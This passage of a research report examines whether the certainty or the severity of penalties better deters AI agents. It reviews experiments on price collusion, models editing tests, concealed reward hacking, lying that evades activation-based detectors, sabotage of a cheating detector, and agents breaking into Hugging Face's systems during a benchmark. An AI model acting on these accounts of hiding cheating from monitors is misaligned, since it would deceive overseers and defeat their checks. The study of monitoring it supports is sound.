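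The other nine agents committed 28 crimes in the first version and 11 in the second, although they received only three sanctions between them. They may have responded to the prompt, which said in one version that a reported crime "may be proven" and in the other that it always would be. This comes closest to testing announced certainty at a fixed severity, but the evidence is weak because it covers one model and few runs, and because the researchers helped design the record-keeping system they were testing.

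*Law in Silico* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to varying severity alone. In it, models played 10,000 people with realistic ages, incomes and backgrounds, who could commit crimes such as shoplifting. The prompt described the consequences at six levels, from none to long prison terms. Simulated crime fell as the consequences became worse, and reached zero at the fourth level. But the prompt also described punishment as more likely at the higher levels. At the mildest level people "rarely get in trouble", while at the fourth, serious consequences were "likely". None of these experiments varies the probability and the size of a penalty independently.

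### Taking the penalty out of profits

*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) compared a warning with a financial penalty for price-fixing, using pairs of DeepSeek-V3.1 agents that set prices in a simulated market. Under one prompt, the agents often charged more than the competitive price. A warning in the prompt only partly corrected this, while deducting expected damages from the agents' profits brought prices close to the competitive level.

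A much smaller model responded differently in *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026). Without intervention, it earned 44 percent of the extra profit available from full collusion. This fell to 28 percent when the prompt said that its behavior would be monitored, but only to 39 percent when another agent imposed fines. Neither result shows whether real deductions work better than warnings, because the models and the penalties both differed. A penalty may not be necessary, since in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) a plain instruction to avoid collusion brought prices down almost to cost.

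### Weighing costs, taking hints or copying people

The toner results could come from agents that weigh the consequences of breaking a rule and guess at them when the prompt states none. A firm rule with no stated penalty may suggest serious consequences, so an agent told that an audit is unlikely and the fine small would expect less punishment than before, as the parents in Haifa may have when they learned of the fine. An optional rule suggests no consequences, so an agent told of any fine would expect more punishment. This would explain why the same small penalty lowered compliance with the firm rule and raised it with the optional one.

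Other results from Okamoto and colleagues do not fit this explanation. In one test under the neutral rule, the prompt included a note in which the procurement director authorized the agent to use any supplier and promised to handle compliance questions. Grok's compliance under the large penalty fell from 100 percent to zero, although the note did not reduce the company's fine.

In another test, the board's policy was for staff to minimize costs and to ignore fines when the expected fine was below the extra price of complying. Under the large penalty, the expected fine was more than twice the extra price, so an agent that compared the two should have bought from the certified supplier. Yet five of the twelve models bought from that supplier at most 4 percent of the time. They seem to have taken the policy as permission to buy the cheapest toner.

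An unlikely audit and a small fine may also suggest to a model that the operator does not take the rule seriously. In *When Do Language Models Cross the Line?*, Qi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found more generally that giving seven models a reason or an authorization for breaking a rule changed their behavior more consistently than changing what was at stake. For example, the share of false records rose from 1.2 to 24.8 percent when the prompt described an internal reporting practice that conflicted with the facts. Some of Okamoto's models obeyed the firm rule whatever the penalty. The researchers compare them to people who obey a law because they consider it legitimate, but models that were simply following the clearest instruction in the prompt would behave the same way.

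The models may also be imitating people, since they learn from human writing, which often treats fines as a cost of doing business. When Wang and colleagues left punishment out of the prompt, one model's simulated shoplifters stole at a rate of 1.16 percent in a country where the actual theft rate was 1.35 percent. But another model produced an assault rate of 12 percent for the same country, where the actual rate was 0.26 percent.

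AI agents also sometimes respond to punishment differently than they would if they were imitating people. In a game described in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), players contribute tokens to a common fund. Allowing players to punish each other raised people's final contributions by about 12 tokens but slightly lowered those of AI agents.

The agents' explanations cannot show which account is right. In 96 percent of the violations that Okamoto and colleagues examined, the agent mentioned the rule or its enforcement, usually while explaining why it recommended an uncertified supplier anyway. A model could write this because it had compared the costs, because it thought the operator wanted the cheaper toner, or because people often justify such purchases that way.

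## What a penalty in training does to a model

A penalty in reinforcement learning changes the model itself, unlike an announced fine. The model attempts many tasks, a grader gives each attempt a reward, and the training program adjusts the model to make highly rewarded behavior more common and poorly rewarded behavior rarer. When a monitor flags an attempt as cheating, the program lowers that attempt's reward.

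A threat works best when nobody has to carry it out, as when drivers never park outside a fire station. A training penalty has no effect until the model cheats and the monitor catches it. Cheating that the monitor misses earns the full reward, so training makes it more common. A burglar who escapes also keeps his loot and comes to think the risk is lower, but he may still see a patrol car or hear that a friend is in prison. The training program adjusts the model using only the rewards.

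### Which human reasons carry over

Most of the reasons people respond more to certainty than to severity do not apply to this kind of training. Long prison sentences deter little partly because their last years are so far away. But one widely used training method gives every token (a word or part of a word) in an attempt the same value, with no discounting, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), so present bias cannot weaken the penalty. Fear plays no part either, and a model has no job or reputation to lose through detection alone.

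A developer who detects a model cheating in training can withhold the reward, much as a caught thief loses his loot. The developer can also add a further penalty.

A training penalty can affect a model much as a threat affects people. OpenAI warns on its alignment blog that a model may come to behave well only where it believes someone is monitoring it. Such a model would adjust its behavior to signs of monitoring, and might misbehave wherever it wrongly thought nobody was checking.

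### Equal averages, unequal training

In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, certainty and severity are perfect substitutes on average, as they are for Becker's risk-neutral offender. If the monitor catches a share d of violations and each detection subtracts L from the reward, the average reward for a violation falls by d × L. The average adjustment to the model depends only on that product, so a penalty of 2 with a 50 percent chance of detection should have the same average effect as a penalty of 100 with a 1 percent chance.

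The two policies differ in how much the penalty varies from one violation to the next. The figures below are this report's own calculations, not experimental results. The variance of the penalty (its average squared distance from the mean) is L²d(1 − d).

| | Penalty 2, detection 50% | Penalty 100, detection 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Average penalty per violation | 1 | 1 |
| Variance | 1 | 99 |
| Chance that 64 violations include no detection | Practically zero | 53% |
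| Violations needed for a 95% chance of at least one detection | 5 | 299 |

A training program adjusts the model after each batch of attempts. With the rare penalty, more than half of all batches with 64 violations contain no penalty, and the model moves toward cheating if cheating otherwise raises its score. In the other batches, at least one attempt scores 100 below the rest, and the program makes a large correction. That correction also discourages whatever else the model did in the same attempt, such as writing clear code. These errors average out over enough batches if each adjustment is small, but the program needs 99 times as many violations to measure the average penalty equally well.

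### When training rescales the penalty

A popular method called group relative policy optimization (GRPO) can remove the effect of severity altogether. The model attempts the same task several times, and the program scores each attempt by comparing it with the others:

score = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation.

The standard deviation, the square root of the variance, measures how spread out the rewards are. Suppose that N attempts would have earned the same reward, but one of them receives a penalty of L. This, too, is an original calculation:

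- The group average falls by L/N, which leaves the penalized attempt L(N − 1)/N below it.
- The standard deviation is L√(N − 1)/N.
- Dividing the first by the second gives the penalized attempt a score of −√(N − 1).

The size of the penalty, L, cancels out. In a group of eight, the penalized attempt scores −2.65 whether the penalty was 2 or 100, and each of the others scores +0.38. If all eight attempts involved cheating, training makes the seven undetected ones more likely.

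The probability of detection still affects how often GRPO adjusts the model. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) points out that GRPO makes no adjustment when all the rewards in a group are equal. For a group of eight violations that would otherwise earn equal rewards, GRPO makes an adjustment about 99 percent of the time if each violation has a 50 percent chance of being caught, but only about 8 percent of the time if each has a 1 percent chance.

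Raising the fine can also fail to deter cheating when only one attempt in the group cheats. Suppose seven attempts fail honestly and earn 0, while the eighth cheats. If the monitor misses it, the cheating attempt earns 1 and scores +2.65. If the monitor catches it and a fine pushes its reward below 0, it scores −2.65, however large the fine. On average, training therefore reinforces cheating unless the monitor catches more than half of it. Without the division by the standard deviation, a fine above 9 would be enough to prevent this even at 10 percent detection. The problem fades in very large groups with many cheating attempts, because the standard deviation of their rewards is nearly the same from one group to the next.

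When training compares solutions in small groups, the size of a penalty matters mainly because it determines whether detected cheating ranks below an honest failure. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) tried several sizes in *HACKTRACE* while training a coding model with GRPO. The prompt permitted shortcuts, and the reward was 1 for passing the visible tests, minus a weight times the monitor's suspicion on a scale from 0 to 1. At a weight of 0.5, about 81 percent of the passing solutions involved cheating, as many as with no penalty. Cheating that the monitor was certain about still earned 0.5, while an honest failure earned nothing. The share was 30 percent at a weight of 1, and between 1 and 5 percent at both 2 and 10. These results fit the ranking explanation, but the monitor was so accurate that a weight of 2 left little cheating for a heavier penalty to remove.

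A very heavy penalty can also weaken what the model learns from the rest of the reward. Suppose a group contains four honest failures, three honest successes and one detected cheat. With a penalty of 2, the successes score 1.51 higher than the failures. With a penalty of 100, they score only 0.03 higher, so the model learns almost nothing from that group about how to solve the task. *GDPO* (2026) proposes rescaling each kind of reward separately before adding them up, which would avoid this problem.

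These results depend on dividing by the standard deviation, which not every developer does. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) criticizes this step for distorting how much weight easy and hard tasks receive. Without the division, the single penalized attempt in a group of eight scores −1.75 for a penalty of 2 and −87.5 for a penalty of 100. Severity then matters again, but the high variance of a rare, heavy penalty also returns.

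### What becomes more likely instead

When a penalty makes one behavior rarer, others must become more common. Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) showed in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* that a penalty boosts the alternatives in proportion to how likely they already are. This works well in mathematics, where they trained a model only by penalizing its wrong answers and its accuracy on a standard set of problems rose from 63.2 to 75.7 percent, almost as high as with GRPO. The model already had a fair chance of giving the right answers, so penalizing the wrong ones made the right ones more likely.

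The most likely alternative to one way of cheating may be another way of cheating. Suppose a model cheats openly 60 percent of the time, cheats in a concealed way 30 percent of the time and works honestly 10 percent of the time. If we treat each behavior as a single choice, one fairly strong penalty on open cheating changes these shares to 44, 44 and 12 percent. A penalty twice as strong changes them to 29, 58 and 13 percent. Nearly all of the lost probability goes to concealed cheating, and the heavier penalty widens its lead over honest work. *Surprising Success, Repeated Failure* (2026) proves more generally that stronger penalties tend to concentrate the remaining probability on fewer alternatives.

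That describes a single adjustment. Over a whole training run, the outcome depends on what concealed cheating itself earns.

### Hochberg's model

Hochberg (2026), in *Fixed or just hidden?*, compares the rewards of four actions. An agent can work honestly, cheat openly, cheat in a concealed way or report that the task is impossible. Some tasks really are impossible, and honest work on those earns nothing. Completing a task earns 1, and so does cheating if the developer does not intervene. Training makes an action more common whenever it pays more than the average of the four. The conditions use these quantities, with the values from his main example:

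- k = 0.01 is the cost of any attempt to cheat;
- c = 0.02 is the extra cost of concealing it;
- d_O = 0.9 is the chance that the monitor detects open cheating;
- d_K = 0.1 is the chance that it detects concealed cheating.

Honest work on a solvable task reduces the payoff by 0.05. The table shows the average payoff of each action, after such deductions, under the three remedies he compares. In the last column, a report that a task is impossible earns 1, but the developer checks a fifth of all reports and gives no reward for the false ones it finds.

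| Action | No remedy | Detected cheating loses its reward | No cheating earns a reward | Detected cheating loses its reward, reports earn 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest work, solvable task | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Honest work, impossible task | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Open cheating | 0.99 | 0.09 | −0.01 | 0.09 |
| Concealed cheating | 0.97 | 0.87 | −0.03 | 0.87 |
| True report | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
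| False report | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.80 |

The first remedy is a penalty equal to the reward. Open cheating then pays 1 − d_O − k and concealed cheating pays 1 − d_K − c − k. Subtracting one from the other shows that concealment pays more than open cheating if

d_O − d_K > c.

The left side is the reduction in risk that concealment brings, and the right side is its cost. In the example, 0.8 is far above 0.02. On an impossible task, the agent's honest alternative is to give up and earn 0, so concealed cheating stops paying only if

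d_K > 1 − c − k,

which means that the monitor has to catch more than 97 percent of it.

On solvable tasks the penalty works, because honest work earns a reward of 0.95 and concealed cheating 0.87. On impossible tasks, concealed cheating gradually replaces open cheating. The agent still cheats on every impossible task, or 30 percent of all attempts, but the monitor flags only 3 percent of attempts, down from 29 percent, so cheating appears to have nearly stopped. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* makes the same point about training in general, that when a behavior seems to have disappeared, the model may only have learned to hide it.

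Agents often cannot tell whether a task is possible. If an agent believes a task has probability w of being impossible, honest work earns an average reward of 0.95 × (1 − w), while concealed cheating earns 0.87 whether or not the task is possible. Cheating then earns more on any task that the agent considers more than about 8 percent likely to be impossible, and many of those tasks have honest solutions.

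### Why the fine must exceed 8.7

The developer could add a fine, φ, on top of the lost reward. Concealed cheating in the example then yields 0.87 − 0.1φ, because the monitor catches a tenth of it. This is negative only if φ is more than 8.7 times the reward. A fine below that level still increases the advantage of concealed cheating over open cheating. With a fine of 5, open cheating yields −4.41 and concealed cheating yields 0.37, so the gap grows from 0.78 without a fine to 4.78. In the human avoidance model, heavier fines likewise gave offenders more reason to spend money on escaping detection.

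False alarms raise the required fine. If the monitor also flags a share f of honest attempts, giving up costs fφ on average, and the fine removes concealed cheating only if

φ × (d_K − f) > 1 − d_K − c − k.

The first row of the table uses Hochberg's example, and the second applies his formula to a better monitor.

| Concealed cheating detected | Fine needed with no false alarms | With 5% false alarms | With 10% false alarms |
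|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8.7 | 17.4 | No fine is enough |
| 50% | 0.94 | 1.04 | 1.18 |

With no false alarms, certainty and severity are perfect substitutes here too. The agent's total loss when caught (the reward plus the fine) must exceed 9.7 at 10 percent detection and 1.94 at 50 percent, which is an expected loss of 0.97 in either case. With false alarms, better detection is preferable to a heavier fine, because the fine also falls on honest attempts. If the monitor flags honest attempts as often as concealed cheating, no fine helps. Even where a fine of 17.4 works, honest work on solvable tasks earns an average reward of only 0.03, because a twentieth of the honest attempts are flagged and lose 18.4 each.

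The developer also cannot calculate the right penalty from the monitor's reports, because that requires knowing how much cheating the monitor misses. Hochberg suggests comparing the monitor with a second one that isn't used in training. If the second monitor is better at catching concealed cheating and keeps flagging more attempts than the first, the agent is probably still cheating.

### Removing the reward or paying for honesty

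The second remedy is to keep cheating from increasing the reward, whether or not anyone detects it. For a coding agent that rewrites its tests, the developer could make the test files read-only and grade the code with tests the agent never sees. Concealed cheating then yields a reward of −0.03, which is worse than giving up, so training never favors it. The change may be slow because the difference in reward is small. The remedy also covers only the flaws that developers know about, and they often learn of flaws from the same monitors that miss concealed cheating.

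The third remedy keeps the penalty and pays the agent for truthfully reporting that a task is impossible. The payment must exceed 0.87, or the agent would do better by cheating. But a generous payment tempts the agent to report difficult tasks as impossible, so the developer has to check some of the reports. When it checks a fifth of them, the agent works honestly if it thinks the chance that a task is impossible is below 8 percent, reports the task if it thinks the chance is above 35 percent, and cheats and conceals it in between. Checking more reports widens that middle range because it makes reporting riskier for an uncertain agent. Checking only 14 percent of reports would eliminate concealed cheating, but the agent would then report every task it considered more than 8 percent likely to be impossible.

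Rewarding reports can also come too late. When Hochberg simulated one small network that learned about all the tasks together, concealed cheating still prevailed on impossible tasks in 50 of 100 runs. On solvable tasks, a report is false and earns less reward than honest work, which probably made the network less likely to report on any task. When the reward for reports began before the penalty, 98 of 100 runs ended with truthful reports.

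OpenAI has adopted part of this remedy. In July 2026, its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while looking for answers to a hacking benchmark. The benchmark had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed with each other. OpenAI is now expanding its graders to reward models for correctly identifying a broken task or stopping safely. When its separate misalignment monitors flag an attempt, OpenAI doesn't change the attempt's reward, because a penalty could train models to hide their misbehavior.

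### What the result depends on

The most important assumption in Hochberg's model is that hiding the cheating barely lowers the agent's payoff. If it lowered the payoff by 0.5 instead of 0.02, cheating would stop being worthwhile once the monitor caught 49 percent of it. The model also assumes that successful cheating earns as much as honest success, and that the agent faces tasks it cannot solve or is unsure about. If the agent were confident of solving every task, the penalty alone would make it honest.

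The model fixes the chance of detecting each kind of cheating, but a real agent might also cheat on a smaller scale. *Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) analyzes agents that choose how much reward to seek by cheating, when larger gains are easier to detect. The agents seek less when pressure from detection increases. Each cheat may then do less damage, but the monitor also catches a smaller share of the remaining cheating.

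Concealed cheating also has to occur before training can reward it. In one set of Hochberg's simulations, it typically took over after 250 updates when it began as 1 percent of the agent's behavior, and after about 18,000 when it began as 0.1 percent. In 7 of the 20 runs that began at 0.1 percent, it had not taken over after 20,000 updates. A real training run might end before then. Developers can also penalize a model for drifting far from its original behavior. Hochberg's simulations don't include this penalty, but Zhu and colleagues note that many developers make it very weak or drop it when training models to reason.

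The figure of 8.7 also assumes that training applies the full fine. Under GRPO, a lone concealed cheat in a group of eight would become more likely on average at 10 percent detection, whatever the size of the fine. Hochberg chose his numbers to illustrate and did not fit them to any real system. His own reanalysis of published training runs found fewer serious failures under heavier penalties.

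## Experiments that penalize detected misbehavior in models

Hochberg's model predicts that a penalty for detected cheating can leave a model cheating in ways the monitor misses. Some experiments with real language models have had that result, but in others the penalized models largely stopped misbehaving.

### Penalizing what a monitor reads in the reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, first tested whether a second model, the monitor, could catch cheating by reading this reasoning. OpenAI was training one of its most advanced models to program, and the model had found two ways to cheat that worked on nearly every task. A monitor that saw only the model's actions caught 60 percent of these cheats, while one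 that also saw its reasoning caught 95 percent.

Baker and colleagues then trained a less advanced model to repair code until it passed a set of tests. The model could edit the tests, although its instructions prohibited this. The researchers counted a solution as cheating if it passed the edited tests but failed the original ones. This measure did not depend on the monitor, which in this experiment read only the model's reasoning. Without a penalty, cheating rose steadily, and halfway through training the monitor caught almost all of it.

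In the penalized version, the model earned its reward only if the solution passed the tests and did not trigger the monitor. Detected cheating therefore earned no reward but brought no further penalty, as in Hochberg's first remedy. The penalized model produced more honest solutions than the unpenalized one and cheated less overall. But it still cheated at a significant rate, and by then the monitor caught almost none of the cheating. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) advised developers not to put strong pressure on the reasoning of their most advanced models.

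The penalty worked best early in training. In one comparison, Baker and colleagues let a penalized model and an unpenalized one each write up to 32 solutions to a task, and kept the first solution the monitor accepted. At first, the penalized model gave more honest solutions, and both gave equally few dishonest ones. About a quarter of the way through training, cheating that the monitor accepted began to rise quickly in the penalized model but stayed low in the other. A developer who could predict this turning point could stop training just before it and keep the benefit. Baker and colleagues could see it only because they had built tasks on which they could recognize cheating without the monitor. On most real tasks, a developer would see the number of flags fall but couldn't tell why.

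The experiment compared one penalty with none, so it does not separate the effect of certainty from that of severity. A heavier penalty would probably have had little effect by the end, because a model isn't penalized for cheating that the monitor doesn't flag. The monitor was also unusually easy to evade because it had no access to the model's edits to the tests. A monitor with access would probably have caught many cheats this simple. More complex cheating may be harder to carry out without revealing it in the reasoning, though Baker and colleagues expect more capable models to get better at hiding it.

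### Varying the chance of detection

Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, came closer to testing certainty on its own. They changed how many lies a detector caught during training while keeping the rewards the same:

- an undetected lie earned 2;
- a truthful answer earned 1;
- a detected lie earned −1.

The penalty for being caught was therefore always 3 points. False alarms did not affect the rewards, because the setup assumed that a more expensive reviewer would check every flagged answer and clear the truthful ones. That assumption matters because a more sensitive detector also raises more false alarms, which make honest work less attractive in Hochberg's model.

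Cundy and Gleave used about 65,000 examples, each with background facts, a question, a true answer and a false one. In one example, a company's log records that its app recommended unsuitable content to children, and the chief financial officer asks whether anything unusual has happened recently. The detector checked for signs of lying in a model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally while processing text. The researchers could adjust the detector's threshold to catch anywhere from about 35 percent of lies to nearly all of them.

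If the detector had caught lies at random, a lie would have earned an average of 2 − 3d points at a detection rate of d, which is less than the 1 point for a truthful answer once d exceeds 1/3. But models trained with GRPO gave mostly deceptive answers whenever the detection rate was below about 0.7.

The likely reason is that the detector missed some kinds of lies much more often than others. Under GRPO a model tries several answers to each question, so it can find the lies that get the highest reward. A detector that catches 60 percent of the lies in the original examples may therefore catch hardly any of the lies that the trained model tells. The models' answers escaped the detector used in training almost every time. Burglars similarly lower their risk of arrest by learning where the police patrol, but here the training process found the lies that the detector missed.

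By contrast, models trained with direct preference optimization (DPO), another common training method, lied in fewer than 25 percent of their answers at realistic detection rates, and the share rose gradually as detection became less likely. DPO uses a fixed set of answer pairs, each labeled to show which answer is preferred, and the model doesn't try out its own answers during training.

The labels help explain the difference. The simulated labelers preferred an undetected lie to the truth 73 percent of the time, and a detected lie 5 percent of the time. A model that lied as often as the labelers preferred lies would lie in 73 percent of its answers if no lies were detected and 5 percent if all were. The table compares such a model with three trained models, each tested on 100 questions.

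| Training method | Lies the detector caught | Expected share of lies from imitation | Actual share of lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 95% | 8% | 8% |
| GRPO | 57% | 34% | 93% |
| DPO | 82% | 17% | 15% |

The DPO model and the GRPO model with the better detector both lied about as often as expected from imitation. For the GRPO model, this was probably because undetected lies were too rare in its data for it to learn which lies were rewarded. The GRPO model with the weaker detector lied almost three times as often as expected from imitation.

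Certainty therefore made a very large difference under GRPO, but most of the change came within a narrow range of detection rates. Raising detection from 40 to 50 percent might have had almost no effect, while raising it from 65 to 75 percent might have made a mostly deceptive model mostly honest. The study cannot show whether certainty matters more than severity, because Cundy and Gleave did not vary the size of the penalty.

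### Staying close to the original model

The threshold of 0.7 also depended on how heavily training penalized the model for drifting from its original behavior, which Cundy and Gleave varied. When the detector caught about 68 percent of lies, a strong penalty for drifting brought lying close to zero, but with a weak penalty about 90 percent of the answers were lies that the detector missed. When the detector caught about 91 percent of lies, the strength of this penalty mattered much less.

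Restraint can make up for poor detection because it keeps the model from moving far toward lies that earn reward. It helps only if the model was fairly honest to begin with, as this one was because its developer, Meta, had already trained it to be honest. Strong restraint on a deceptive model would tend to preserve the deception.

Cundy and Gleave advise developers who train with lie detectors to use ones that catch more than 90 percent of lies, keep the restraint strong, avoid training methods that let the model explore, and check the result with a separate monitor. They are unsure how well this would work for the most advanced models, because developers of reasoning models increasingly use weak restraint and a more capable model might need fewer examples to learn which lies go undetected. The models they tested had at most 8 billion parameters and showed no clear trend with size.

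### Heavier penalties and better behavior

Cundy and Gleave's 2026 project with Taufeeque and Heimersheim, the Obfuscation Atlas, varied the severity of the penalty. The team trained two models to write programs and rewarded them for passing a visible test, while keeping other tests hidden. A probe, which reads a model's activations for signs of deception, scored each attempt, and the penalty depended on this score. The team used penalty weights of 1, 3 and 10.

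Hochberg reanalyzed the team's released results. For each training run, he compared the share of programs that passed the visible test with the share that passed every test. A large gap means the model often wrote programs that passed the visible test without solving the problem. The original study treated a gap of more than 30 percentage points as a sign of deception.

| Penalty weight | Runs | Runs with a gap above 30 points | Share |
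|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29 | 21 | 72% |
| 1 | 86 | 46 | 53% |
| 3 | 90 | 31 | 34% |
| 10 | 90 | 13 | 14% |

Heavier penalties were associated with better behavior, which is evidence against the simple view that only certainty matters. The improvement per unit of weight shrank as the weight increased. The share of runs with large gaps fell by about 19 percentage points with the first unit, another 19 over the next two, and 20 over the next seven. But large proportional increases in weight were still associated with large reductions in that share, which was about a third lower at a weight of 3 than at 1, and more than half lower at 10 than at 3. By contrast, even doubling a long prison sentence seems to add little deterrence.

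The result is consistent with Hochberg's model, in which a large enough fine eliminates concealed cheating if the monitor flags it more often than honest work. The form of the penalty may also have helped. In Baker and colleagues' experiment, the model lost its whole reward if the monitor flagged an attempt and otherwise lost nothing. A penalty based on a score can lower the reward even when the score indicates only mild suspicion, and a heavier weight on the penalty lowers it further.

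The table is weaker evidence than an experiment that changed only the penalty, because it combines two models, three sets of training data for the probes and five strengths of restraint. Some combinations are also missing from the released data. A small gap does not prove that a model is good or honest, because a model that fails both the visible test and the hidden ones also has a small gap.

A low probe score does not guarantee honest behavior either. Of the 266 runs with a penalty, 119 ended with an average score of 0.1 or less, but 75 of these still had a gap of more than 10 points. Hochberg then checked the 119 runs using scores for the same text from an unchanged copy of the original model. This second check removed 52 runs, including 42 with gaps of more than 10 points. Of the 67 runs that passed both checks, 33 still had such a gap, and all 33 had a weak restraint on drifting from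 the original model. The original study likewise found honest behavior when the penalty and the restraint were both strong enough.

None of these experiments measured how often the probe caught each kind of cheating, so their results cannot show whether raising detection by 10 percent would have helped more than raising the penalty by 10 percent.

### Other experiments

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, found a case where penalties worked well. According to Hochberg's summary of the study, models learned to cheat in programming tasks used to train Claude, then began to misbehave in other ways. When the researchers asked the main model to write a tool for detecting cheating, it tried to sabotage the tool in 12 percent of trials. Ordinary safety training on chat-like prompts made the models behave well in conversation but left them misaligned when they worked as agents. Using a classifier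 to penalize the cheating itself during training prevented both the cheating and the wider misbehavior. But the cheating was blatant and easy to detect, so the study does not show what happens when the monitor misses much of it.

Another Anthropic experiment supports combining monitors. Researchers rewarded a model for putting hidden flaws into code and penalized it if a monitor detected them. The model learned to evade a monitor that read only its code, and also one that read its code and reasoning. When the researchers used both monitors, the model's reasoning no longer helped it escape detection. Two monitors raise the chance of detection most when they miss different things.

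*Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT*, a research note from the MATS training program, suggests that the problem Baker and colleagues found may arise even when developers grade only a model's actions and final answers and leave its reasoning alone. It describes a small model trained on puzzles that it could solve only by cheating. A judge that never saw the model's reasoning penalized the model when its visible explanations admitted to the cheating. The admissions became rarer in both the explanations and the reasoning, although the model still cheated in most attempts. The same network writes both kinds of text, so a habit learned in one can spread to the other.

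The penalty reduced the share of puzzles the model passed from 93.8 percent to 82.6 percent. The setup was also artificial, because honest work could never earn the main reward, the cheating took little or no reasoning, and the penalty applied to admitting the cheating rather than to doing it. A larger model might also distinguish more sharply between its reasoning and its answer, which would weaken the effect.

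### What developers do with flagged attempts

Hochberg reports, citing OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), that when OpenAI's misalignment monitors flag an attempt, the company leaves the attempt's reward unchanged and keeps the attempt in the training data. The monitoring system starts with probes of a model's activations, followed by several automated reviews and then a human response. One of its stated aims is to monitor agents "without incentivizing obfuscation or evasion."

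Keeping the monitor's flags out of training preserves their value as evidence. A decline in flags is then less likely to mean that models have learned to hide their cheating. People can still use a flag to stop or investigate an agent, or to repair a faulty task.

OpenAI may still use some penalties. Its task graders, which are separate from the misalignment monitors, judge whether and how a model completed its task. Hochberg notes that if these graders lower the reward for misbehavior they detect, they impose a penalty like the one in his model. They also reward models for identifying a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely, so a model given an impossible task can earn reward without cheating.

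Keeping monitors separate from rewards has proved difficult. *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, by the AI safety organization Redwood Research, discusses OpenAI's discovery that graders had been able to read the reasoning of several recent models during training. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports a similar mistake at Anthropic, where a technical error exposed about 8 percent of the reasoning of Claude Mythos to the system that set its rewards. The same error affected two earlier models, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and went unnoticed for a long time.

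OpenAI found no clear sign that its models had become harder to monitor, and Redwood Research mostly agreed with its analysis. This is mildly reassuring about weak, accidental pressure, but it is little evidence about a deliberate penalty, because a grader that can read the reasoning does not necessarily penalize what it finds there. Also, in Baker and colleagues' experiment, the harm appeared only after the penalty had been applied for some time.

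### The case for penalizing anyway

If successful cheating keeps its reward, training makes it more common, even when a monitor has caught it. In Anthropic's study, rewarded cheating also led to worse behavior in other situations, so a developer that tolerates cheating to protect a monitor may end up with a more dangerous model.

Penalties have also reduced misbehavior in several experiments. In Baker and colleagues' experiment, the penalized model still cheated less than the unpenalized one at the end of training. Cundy and Gleave's models were mostly honest when the detector caught nearly all lies. A developer has a reasonable case for a penalty if it has a very accurate monitor, strong restraint and, as Hochberg suggests, a separate monitor to check for concealment.

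The main reply is that developers can often remove the reward for cheating without adding a penalty. When OpenAI staff learned of the two cheats that worked on nearly every task, they fixed the bugs that allowed them, and cheating fell sharply. As with Hochberg's second remedy, fixes guided by a monitor may leave the cheating that the monitor misses. Baker and colleagues recognized this risk but had found no evidence that this happened.

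Baker and colleagues use the term "monitorability tax" for the performance a developer gives up to keep a model's reasoning readable. Whether this loss is worth accepting depends on how long the reasoning stays informative. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki and colleagues (2026) found that better pretraining improved models' ability to solve problems without writing out their reasoning, and that reinforcement learning could increase their control over what they write in it. Both abilities are imperfect measures of monitorability, but the researchers expect reasoning to become harder to monitor as models become more intelligent.

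If they are right, developers who avoid penalties are protecting something that will lose some of its value anyway. But penalizing models for that reason would also become riskier, because the monitor would catch less misbehavior, and Cundy and Gleave's GRPO models learned to deceive when the detection rate was too low.
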